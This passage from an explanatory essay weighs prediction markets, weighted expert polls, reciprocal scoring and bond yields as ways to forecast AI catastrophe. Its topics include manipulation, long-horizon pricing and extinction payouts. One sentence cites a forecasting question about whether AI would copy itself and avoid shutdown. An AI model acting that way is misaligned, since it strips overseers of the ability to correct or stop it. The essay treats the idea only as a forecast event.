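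Limits are also hard to enforce against someone who opens several accounts. Even if everyone obeys, a limit in dollars favours people who want to raise the price of a rare event. With *b* at $100 and a limit of $100 per person, one trader could raise the price from 1 cent to 64 cents, and at least five others would have to trade to bring it back down. A limit on the number of contracts avoids this, because under the LMSR, moving the price from 1 cent to 3 cents takes the same number of contracts as moving it back, about 112. One trader could then reverse another's trade, though only by staking much more money.

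### Who would want to move the price?

In 2003, the government cancelled DARPA's planned Policy Analysis Market, partly because of concern about manipulation. The market was meant to forecast political instability in the Middle East. Critics feared that terrorists would trade to draw attention away from their real targets, although the market would not have taken bets on where or when attacks would happen. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

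A price on AI risk could attract both kinds of manipulation. An AI company raising money or opposing a new law would want a low price. A campaign group that wanted the law, or a company whose rivals would suffer most from it, would want a high price. Investors could also push the price either way if AI companies' shares responded to it.

Manipulators need more money to make AI look safe than to make it look dangerous, but they usually get it back. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 3% and a company spends $110 to lower the price from 3 cents to 1 cent. There is a 97% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the company makes a profit of $2.04 and looks like a good forecaster. Someone who spends $2.04 to raise the price from 1 cent to 3 cents will almost certainly lose the money and look like an alarmist, even if the true probability was 3% all along. So an official can't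 tell from traders' profits on one such contract who was manipulating the price.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. For a prediction market, this would mean that no AI company runs it or decides whether a disputed incident counts. Banning the companies' employees from trading is harder to justify, because some of them have information that would improve the forecast. The exchange could instead require them to disclose their employer, so that others can judge their trades accordingly.

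| Design choice | Effect on the price of a rare disaster | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger *b* | Steadier, but correcting it takes more money and the operator can lose more | Follows from the LMSR formula |
| 5% fee on withdrawals | Can stay near 6 cents when the true probability is 1% | Calculation only |
| Price step of one cent | Can't show differences between probabilities below 1% | Calculation only |
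| LMSR instead of an order book | More trades and smaller jumps, with no consistent gain in accuracy | One simulation, with traders who mostly don't learn from each other |
| Order book with many linked contracts | Less accurate, because trading is spread too thinly | One experiment, with four groups of three students |
| More traders | Probably recovers faster from manipulation | Field experiment on 817 markets, few of them with prices near zero |
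| An outside forecast that traders can consult | May recover faster from manipulation | Same experiment, but only weakly significant |
| Position limit in dollars | Less influence for rich traders, whether informed or not, but easier to raise than to lower | Calculation only |
| Position limit in contracts | Less influence for rich traders, with the same limit on moves up and down | Calculation only |

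## Does a market beat simply pooling the experts' answers?

An official could avoid choosing a market's liquidity setting, fee and position limit by asking the experts for their probabilities and averaging them. The best evidence on how much accuracy this would lose comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment by the Good Judgment Project. Over two seasons, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a continuous double auction market or a prediction poll, in which people stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Across 261 events, the market's prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll's forecasts in both seasons.

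The ranking changed when the experimenters gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Team forecasts pooled this way beat the market, by the widest margin early in long-running questions. The analysis left out superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they can't explain the result. But team members could share information, so some of their advantage may have come from discussion.

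### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed that difference in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by using the same people for both methods. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Each trader had to state how likely the event was before placing an order. The project scored forecasts from 0 to 2, and halving its scores puts them on the scale where always answering 50% earns 0.25.

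| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Mean of all stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Mean of the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, extremised | 0.105 |
| Average of the market price and the extremised pool | 0.105 |

Each person's weight ranged from 0.1 to 1 according to past accuracy, and the formula raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. Extremising then pushed the pooled probability away from 50% by squaring its odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

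The final pool's lead over the market price could easily be due to chance. However, averaging the pool with the price gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone, so the price did not fully reflect what the traders knew.

The simple mean scored worse than the market largely because it included old answers. Dropping them closed about 60% of the gap, and doing so requires no record of who has been accurate. An organiser could get a similar benefit by asking everyone to answer in the same week.

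These results don't show that a survey could replace the market. The traders saw the latest price and the order book when they stated their beliefs, so their answers already drew on what others had done. Their pay didn't depend on their trading results, and larger stakes might have changed how carefully they traded.

Extremising is also risky for rare disasters because it always moves a forecast away from 50%, even when the evidence supports moving it closer. It works in Hanson's example of two experts who found separate evidence and each arrived at 10%, because squaring those odds gives the correct joint estimate of 1.2%. But for the superforecaster and the AI expert whose separate evidence jointly supported 10.5%, squaring the odds of their mean belief of 1.69% gives 0.03%, about 350 times too low.

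The result also depends on the exponent. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the following season the project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones instead of 2. A pooled forecast of 3% becomes 0.5% with an exponent of 1.5, 1% with 1.32 and 0.1% with 2. The project could choose among them because it had hundreds of resolved questions, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

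### Choosing the forecasters

Atanasov and colleagues found that the choice of forecasters mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. On 136 questions in the tournament's last season, they compared ordinary forecasters with elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The market this time used the LMSR, and the poll used teams and the full weighting formula. The scores are again halved, and they use a version of the Brier score that gives partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers.

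| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.087 (122 people) |
| Weighted team poll | 0.102 (430 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |

The elite groups' errors were about 21% smaller than the ordinary groups', although the elite groups had less than a third as many members. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant, and among ordinary forecasters it reversed when Atanasov and colleagues used the standard Brier score. Even a simple average of the elite teams' forecasts beat the weighted forecasts of the ordinary teams.

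The comparison between markets and polls is less reliable for elite forecasters, because some of them chose which method to use and most of the others kept the one they had used before. An official who wanted an elite panel on AI catastrophe would also have to select its members by their accuracy on other questions, and in the 2022 tournament that accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risk.

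The same project offers better evidence on order books than Klingert and Meyer's simulation. In its third season, it randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to trade on 147 questions using either an order book or the LMSR. The LMSR was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders. A small market of AI experts would probably also have few traders per question, which is a good reason to give it an automated market maker.

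### How much better is a market?

In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) agree that markets are often more accurate but argue that the advantage is very small. They examined over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. In football, the Las Vegas betting market predicted the final points difference with a root mean squared error of 13.3 points. Averaging the forecasts in an online prize contest gave an error 1% larger.

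A simple statistical model did only 3% worse than the market. It starts with a 58% chance that the home team wins and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the model gives the home team about 70%. It uses no other information that a bettor might study, such as injuries or the weather.

Most football games are fairly even, so a poor method may lose little accuracy by failing to spot clear favourites. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, and the gap in accuracy was still small. For films, whose revenues vary enormously, a model based on the number of cinema screens and web searches had an error 6% larger than that of a play-money market.

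All of these subjects have plenty of public data. The finding that a few numbers capture most of what can be predicted may not carry over to AI risk, where forecasters can't agree on which numbers matter. Still, it suggests that a sponsor should compare an expert market with a cheap alternative before paying for the market.

### What 70 cents has meant

Newer data make it possible to check prices across many subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and fitted the equation

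log-odds that the event happens = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices are calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and extremising them with *b* as the exponent corrects this. The table applies Le's estimates of *b* for Kalshi to a 70-cent contract and, for simplicity, treats *a* as zero.

| Subject | Chance implied by 70 cents, one to two days before the contract closes | More than a month before |
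|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents almost regardless of how much time remained before the outcome, and Polymarket showed the same pattern. In most other subjects, this mainly affected contracts with a long time to run. But Dana and colleagues found that extremising, which moves prices away from 50 cents, did not improve the prices in their own political market, so a correction that works on one exchange may not work on another.

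Le's data don't support applying the same correction to a 3-cent price on AI catastrophe, because they exclude prices below 5 cents. The long-run figure for politics would turn that price into a probability of 0.24%. AI also isn't one of the six subjects, and technology launches on Polymarket fall into a miscellaneous category.

### Whether an event happens and when

The price of a contract with a deadline combines a forecast of whether something will happen with a forecast of when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates the two by comparing Polymarket contracts that ask the same question with different deadlines. For example, the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while one with a deadline of December 31 cost 75 cents. Together, these prices implied a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if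 one happened, a 27% chance (20/75) that it would come within the week.

In 282 such sets of contracts on geopolitical conflicts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing. One day before the first news report, the price was at least 50 cents for 56% of the unscheduled events that had a contract trading. It was also at least 50 cents for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knows in advance.

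The 56% doesn't prove the prices were wrong. If each of a hundred possible strikes has a 40% chance of happening tomorrow, a perfect market will price each at 40 cents, and about 40 will happen. Fan and colleagues also didn't compare the prices with experts' forecasts of the same events, so pooling such forecasts might have done no better.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same structure. The 2026 expert panel's median probabilities were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Treated as a single forecast, these medians imply that if a catastrophe happens this century, there is a 6% chance that it happens by 2030 and a 40% chance that it happens by 2050. The experience with conflicts is a reason to be more cautious about the 6% and 40% than about the 5%.

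### The many or the few?

Polymarket's accuracy may come from a small number of its traders. Fan and colleagues cite research that found this, and in their own results, the top 1% of accounts with a positive timing profit took 80% of that profit. They estimate that only 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts they tested had real skill at timing.

Yet knowing what the skilled accounts had bought in the past day did not improve predictions based on current prices. A few traders could still be making the price accurate. If their trades move the price immediately, copying them a day later adds nothing.

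Le's data on trade size are also ambiguous. On Kalshi, political prices were much further from calibration in trades of more than 100 contracts than in trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference was too uncertain to confirm. The Kalshi pattern could mean that large bettors are poorly informed, but it could also arise because well-informed bettors trade most when the price is wrong. For example, a well-informed bettor would buy heavily at 70 cents if the true chance were 83%.

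If accuracy comes from a few people, an expert market could be small, as the results from the 122 elite traders also suggest. Its accuracy would then depend heavily on whether the people with the best information took part.

### Markets on AI questions

Contracts on AI are common and resolve regularly, but few would help an official. In an analysis for Asterisk (2026), the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, counted dozens of markets where people bet on which company would have the best AI model on a given date. Trading in them totaled $25 million. He considers these markets too poor to guide anyone's decisions. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, for example, rely on a ranking based on users' votes rather than performance on tasks.

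He also examined 5,703 resolved markets on subjects he judged useful, including AI. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship. Too few questions overlapped for him to say whether the real-money exchanges were more accurate than Manifold or Metaculus. He heads a company that competes with these exchanges for attention, so he has an interest in the answer, but the lack of matching questions is a real obstacle.

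None of these analyses compares the accuracy of traders and AI experts on the same AI questions. The 2022 tournament scored experts' forecasts of benchmark results, but its participants did not trade. The closest thing to a market of AI experts may be the small markets in which academics bet on whether behavioural experiments will replicate. Dana and colleagues list these among the successes of prediction markets.

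Some comparisons on technology more broadly have not been scored. In June 2026, Scientific American reported that Polymarket gave a 3% chance that a quantum computer would work out the private key to a Bitcoin address by the end of 2026, and 16% by the end of 2027. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought these dates were probably too early. The 3% might not reflect what traders believe, because they earn so little by correcting a price that low.

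### If AI forecasters are as good

By mid-2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best human ones. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast about fifty questions. People took the first two places in the spring, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In early September, two AI models took the top spots, the news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

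One Cup can't show that AI is now better, because it has only about a seventh of the questions that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's test would need to detect a small advantage. Rankings also change a lot between seasons. Only two of the ten best people in the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events could still turn out to be right.

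The start-ups' founders make larger claims. One of Preseen's founders reportedly turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Astral Codex Ten also reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. These are the companies' own accounts of products they are selling. Even if they are accurate, the profits may have come from speed, since a program can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. The profits would also be a reason to distrust prices in Kalshi's smaller markets, because a program using mostly public information could only have made that much if many prices were wrong.

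An AI forecast is also cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for FutureSearch's estimate that the US rate of respiratory infections has a 7% chance of halving by 2040. The program took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A human superforecaster put the chance at 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

If AI forecasters match an expert market on public evidence, the market is worth its cost only if it adds information they can't find. For example, engineers at an AI company might know that a safety test went badly or that a release will be late. A sponsor could test whether their trades add anything by using the method Dana and colleagues used to test stated beliefs. She would collect AI forecasts on a few hundred questions, made without access to the market, average them with the market prices, and check whether the averages were more accurate than the AI forecasts alone. If they weren't,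 she could stop paying for the market.

### When is trading worth the trouble?

Private information is the best reason to run a market. A survey gives an engineer with bad test results little reason to reveal them, while a market lets her profit from them without explaining her trades. However, her employer may forbid her to trade, and other traders may stay away if they expect to lose to insiders.

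A market is also useful when news arrives quickly. Goel and colleagues describe a contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination, whose price collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference. A quarterly survey would not have shown the change for weeks. But few decisions about AI policy depend on an answer within minutes, and an organiser can ask a panel for new forecasts after a major event.

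Markets and pools both benefit when questions resolve often, because the outcomes move money towards accurate traders and let a pool's organiser give accurate forecasters more weight. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying people who would forecast well later. So a weighted pool should do about as well as a market when the evidence is public, the forecasters update regularly and enough questions have resolved to set the weights.

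A market therefore suits questions about release dates and benchmark scores fairly well, because company staff know things that others don't and the answers come within months. For questions about a new AI law, a weighted pool would probably be as accurate as a market and easier to run, because the drafts and most of the arguments are public. For a catastrophe by 2050, there are no past outcomes from which to set the pool's weights or the traders' wealth. The organiser can still ask all the experts in the same week and publish every answer beside the median, so that an official can see whether the experts broadly agree on a median of 2% or a few of them answered 20%.

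## Can a market price a catastrophe that is decades away?

An expert can answer a survey question about 2050 in a few minutes, but to buy a contract on the same question, she has to leave money with the exchange for 24 years. She can't collect if the catastrophe kills everyone, and if people survive, someone has to decide whether AI caused it. Each of these problems can make the price differ from what traders believe, and solving one may not solve the others.

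### Money that earns nothing for 24 years

Suppose all traders believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 3%. They care only about their average winnings, and they can earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate a dollar grows to $2.56 in 24 years, so a dollar paid in 2050 is worth 39 cents today. A "yes" contract pays 3 cents on average in 2050, so it is worth about 1.2 cents today. A "no" contract pays 97 cents on average and is worth about 38 cents.

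A "yes" and a "no" contract together always pay $1, so buying "no" at 38 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 62 cents. These traders will buy "yes" below 1.2 cents and sell it above 62 cents, but none of them gains by trading at prices in between. If a sponsor opened the market at 50 cents, the price could stay there even though every trader put the probability at 3%.

| Contract resolves in | "Yes" prices that traders who believe 3% would leave alone |
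|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9 to 6.7 cents |
| 4 years | 2.6 to 17 cents |
| 24 years | 1.2 to 62 cents |
| 74 years | 0.2 to 95 cents |

A trader could plan to sell before 2050, but she profits only if the price has moved towards her estimate by then. Other traders face the same problem, so they have less reason to move the price.

These ranges show where a price can stay but don't predict where it will settle. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 Intrade markets. More than 100 days before expiry, prices of 20 and 80 cents were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. The economist Werner Antweiler attributes this to the money each side ties up. The buyer of a cheap contract ties up a few cents and the seller most of a dollar,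 so waiting costs the seller more, which pushes low prices up. Traders also earn little by correcting small probabilities, even when the contract expires soon.

### Paying interest on contracts

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did so in September 2025. In early 2026 their rates were 3.25% and 4%. If an exchange pays as much as traders could earn elsewhere, waiting costs them nothing, and the range from 1.2 to 62 cents shrinks to a single price of 3 cents. Traders who expect to earn 10% a year from stocks still have a reason to stay away. Interest also depends on the contract's current price, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, not the $500 she paid.

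When Maresca wrote, no contract with a horizon of more than 18 months had both opened and resolved under these schemes, so there were no real data on whether interest makes long-term prices more accurate. Maresca instead simulated markets of ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2. Prompts gave five traders a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. Each trader had $10,000 and saw the results of 200 random draws, whose probability of success matched the probability of the event. That probability was 5% in half the markets and 95% in the others.

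The traders used an order book for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In some markets the event resolved after four days, too soon for either asset to earn much. In others it resolved after two years, during which the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average. Half of the markets of each length paid interest at the safe rate. Maresca ran 100 markets of each kind.

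| Result after the last round | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Average gap between price and true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

Interest more than tripled the share of wealth that traders committed to the two-year markets. Without interest, the longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of price error, and interest removed about 83% of that. A version of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6 points, which would put the price of a 5% event at around 11 cents. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have exaggerated how much long horizons reduce accuracy, and that the main benefit of interest is getting people to trade.

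The prices were not very accurate even in the four-day markets. They were off by about 2 points, which is a large error when the true probability is 5%. Averaging the ten traders' signals would have reduced the error to about 0.4 points.

The experiment's two years passed in a single step, so no trader needed the money for something else, read worrying news or wondered whether the exchange would survive. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they had rarely bought contracts in trial runs, so the participation figures don't predict what a real public would do. Maresca argues that language models are a fair test because the cost of waiting affects traders through rational calculation. That is a good reason to believe that interest encourages trading, but the effect on people could be quite different in size. It could also differ over 24 years, since the experiment covered only two.

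### Nobody collects on extinction

The earlier example of a superforecaster and an AI expert who trade on human extinction assumed that the winner could collect. Without that assumption, their beliefs stop mattering. A trader with wealth *w* who buys *x* contracts at price *p* can no longer spend her winnings or miss her losses if the event happens. The only part of her expected utility that still depends on the trade is

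(1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *xp*)

where *q* is her probability of extinction. For any price above zero, this gets larger as *x* gets smaller, so she wants to sell. Changing *q* from 0.38% to 3%, or even to 90%, multiplies the whole expression by a different number but leaves her best trade the same. Everyone wants to sell, nobody wants to buy, and the price falls towards zero.

The market might not settle on a price if the exchange pays no interest on collateral. Someone who sells a contract that pays a dollar if humanity is extinct by 2050 has to set aside a dollar to cover the payout. She gets it back in every future where she is alive, but a dollar in 2050 is worth only 39 cents today, so she won't sell for less than 61 cents. Nobody who means to hold the contract until 2050 will buy it at any price, because they would have to be dead for it to pay. A speculator might still pay 1 cent in the hope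 of selling for 5 cents after bad news, but the last buyer could never collect.

The problem is less severe if most people survive. Suppose an event would kill 10% of humanity, and the exchange pays enough interest to compensate traders for waiting. Traders give the event a 3% chance. Each expects a 90% chance of surviving it and, if she survives, a 50% chance that the exchange can still pay. The contract is then worth about 1.4 cents. But survivors might need money badly, and if a dollar mattered three times as much to them as it does in normal times, the contract would be worth 3.9 cents. The price could therefore be well below or somewhat above the traders' belief, and an official wouldn't know which.

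AIRO also forecasts smaller losses. After one of these, nearly all traders would be alive to collect any winnings and the exchange would still be open, so a price could mean roughly what it means in other markets.

### Did AI cause it?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people about extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause". If a man used a chatbot's advice to make a virus, and a government's mistakes let it spread, the AI, the man and the government would all have contributed. A trader would have to forecast both the pandemic and whether the person judging the market's outcome would count AI as a proximate cause.

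A judge's mistakes about whether AI caused a catastrophe can distort a small probability a lot. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the judge blames AI for a catastrophe. If AI has a 3% chance of causing one and the judge would recognise its role half the time, those cases add 1.5 cents to the price. If other catastrophes have a 5% chance and the judge would wrongly blame AI for a fifth of them, they add another cent. The total price of 2.5 cents is close to 3%, but two fifths of it comes from disasters that AI didn't cause.

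Precise wording helps with part of the problem. In one question, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several kinds of damage, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These thresholds define how much harm is enough, but someone would still have to decide whether an AI system froze the accounts or an official did so on its recommendation.

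A sponsor could split the question into two contracts. One would pay if more than 10% of humanity died within five years from any cause. The other would pay if a named panel held AI responsible, and traders would get their money back if no such disaster happened. Disputes about blame would then affect only the second contract's price.

### Paying people to predict each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which scores forecasts without waiting for the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay within weeks, while the forecasters are still alive, and doesn't need a ruling on what AI caused.

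This may reward agreement rather than truth. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each answer, even zero, is stable, because a forecaster who expects the other two to give it gains nothing by giving a different one.

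The proposed solution is to include someone who always does the work. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three is such a person, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to do the research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly explains that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. The payment itself rewards agreement, so it encourages accuracy only if participants expect accuracy from each other.

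Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy (direct scoring) and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which also took into account how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than direct scoring.

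That is encouraging, but the superforecasters in the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people who tried to match them were predicting forecasters who had a reason to be right. No one can offer either group such a prize for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

A well-known public estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose the background material gives an estimate of 5%, a forecaster's own research suggests 1%, and she considers the two equally reliable, so her best estimate is 3%. She knows the other forecasters have all read the 5% estimate, but she can't see the research they have each done, so the 5% is a better guide to their answers than her own research is. If everyone cares equally about being right and matching the others, the stable outcome is for her to answer about 3.7%. If they care only about matching, she should answer 5%. The 2022 tournament ran this risk because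 most of the earlier estimates in its background material were 5%.

Forecasters also gain nothing from private evidence, because the other team doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams don't solve the problem for evidence that isn't public, such as a confidential safety test at an AI company.

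### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market ends with some fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one, *r*. Someone who changes it from *a* to *b* receives an amount proportional to

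*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

With a scale of $1,000, a trader who raises the forecast from 3% to 6% gains $41 if the final forecast is 10% and loses about $10 if it is 3%.

Srinivasan and colleagues use the final forecaster's prediction in place of the true answer, because she has seen everyone else's forecasts. An earlier participant might try to mislead her, but a lie has little effect if enough well-informed people forecast in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided the participants are rational, share a prior, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the opening forecast, but they then earn nothing.

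For AI risk, the method's weak point is its assumption that participants share a prior, because the sceptics and concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration started from different assumptions. In that situation, the method rewards a good guess about who will speak last. A participant who thinks the last person is equally likely to say 0.12% or 20% earns most by saying about 10%, whatever she believes.

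Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, suggest a play-money market that settles by a random draw. If the final price is 10 cents, each contract has a 10% chance of paying. A trader with evidence can buy at 3 cents, publish the evidence, and profit if it persuades others to raise the price. This encourages traders to share their arguments, which ordinary markets don't do, but it would reward a wrong argument just as well if it were persuasive.

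An ordinary market that settles at its own final price is harder to defend. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market on scientific replications that correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence that such markets work, because the participants traded believing that the actual results would decide their payments.

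### Finding questions that resolve sooner

Another approach still uses real outcomes, but ones that will be known sooner. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters said how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate. The researchers call the result a conditional tree because the long-run estimate branches depending on which earlier events occur.

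They ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A question about an alarming event scores low if the event is very unlikely. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said this was true of the adversarial collaboration's question about whether AI would copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but they gave that only about a 1% chance.

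McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. But on a scale where 100% is the maximum, their best question scored only 6.3%, and the best platform question 0.3%. The method is also slow and expensive, and only eight people supplied the ratings, some of them very quickly.

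A sponsor could list contracts on the best near-term questions and use the prices to update a long-run estimate. Take the concerned participant described earlier, whose estimate is 6.2% if a certain event happens by 2030 and 29.7% if it doesn't. If the contract on that event trades at 20 cents, her overall estimate is 25%. If the price rises to 40 cents, her estimate falls to about 20%. Traders can collect on this contract after only four years. But if the market pays no interest on their stakes, traders who think the event has a 20% chance would still have no reason to trade at any price between 17 and 32 cents. The figures of 6.2% and 29.7% are also one person's judgement, which no market has tested.

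Questions that resolve sooner tend to be less informative. The highest-scoring question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and society responds badly, doesn't resolve until 2050.

### Lending to people who expect the end

Someone who expects extinction can bet on it by taking the money first, because she couldn't collect a payout afterwards. A sceptic lends her $100 now, and she repays him with interest in 2050 if the world survives.

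Suppose an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 3% borrows from a lender who puts it at 0.38%. At an ordinary interest rate of 4%, she would owe $256. The lender needs a promise of about $257 to make up for the chance that he is never repaid. The expert would promise up to $264 because she thinks it slightly more likely that she will never have to repay. They can agree on any interest rate between 4.02% and 4.13%.

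The gap is so small that other concerns would hide it. A lender who sees a 1% chance each year that the borrower will go bankrupt will want about one percentage point more interest, roughly nine times the gap. Loans reveal more when beliefs are extreme, since someone who believes the chance of extinction is 20% would pay almost 5% interest. Loans also don't need anyone to rule on the outcome, but only because they cover extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and asteroids.

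| Remedy | Locked-up money | No payout after extinction | Deciding whether AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on contracts | Solved if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere | Not solved | Not solved |
| Reciprocal scoring | Avoided, but rewards agreement | Avoided | No ruling needed |
| Self-resolving market | Avoided, but rewards agreement with the last forecaster | Avoided | No ruling needed |
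| Near-term questions | Smaller | Avoided if the events are survivable | Still needs rulings, on smaller events |
| Loans repaid if the world survives | The lender earns interest | The borrower gets the money first | Avoided by covering every cause |

### Interest rates as an indirect market

The bond market works like this loan on a much larger scale, since governments and companies borrow for decades at a time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that it should already reflect what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save for 2050 if they think they may be dead by then, or if they expect AI to make them so rich that an extra dollar will matter little to them. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation).

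A common simple model gives the real interest rate as approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the annual chance of an event that makes savings worthless to them, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A 3% chance of extinction by 2050 is about 0.13% a year, which adds 0.13 percentage points to the interest rate. If *γ* is 1 and investors become certain that growth will rise from 2% to 30% a year, the rate rises by 28 percentage points. An expected boom should therefore be far easier to detect in interest rates than a 3% risk of extinction.

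Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In an earlier post, they pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or the market was badly wrong.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how US bond yields changed around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates. For bonds of 10 years or longer, only 2% to 3% of these sets had average yield changes as extreme. The result was weaker with a window of five days on each side. Yields moved downward more consistently around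 releases than at other times, but the changes were no larger. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger moves in no particular direction.

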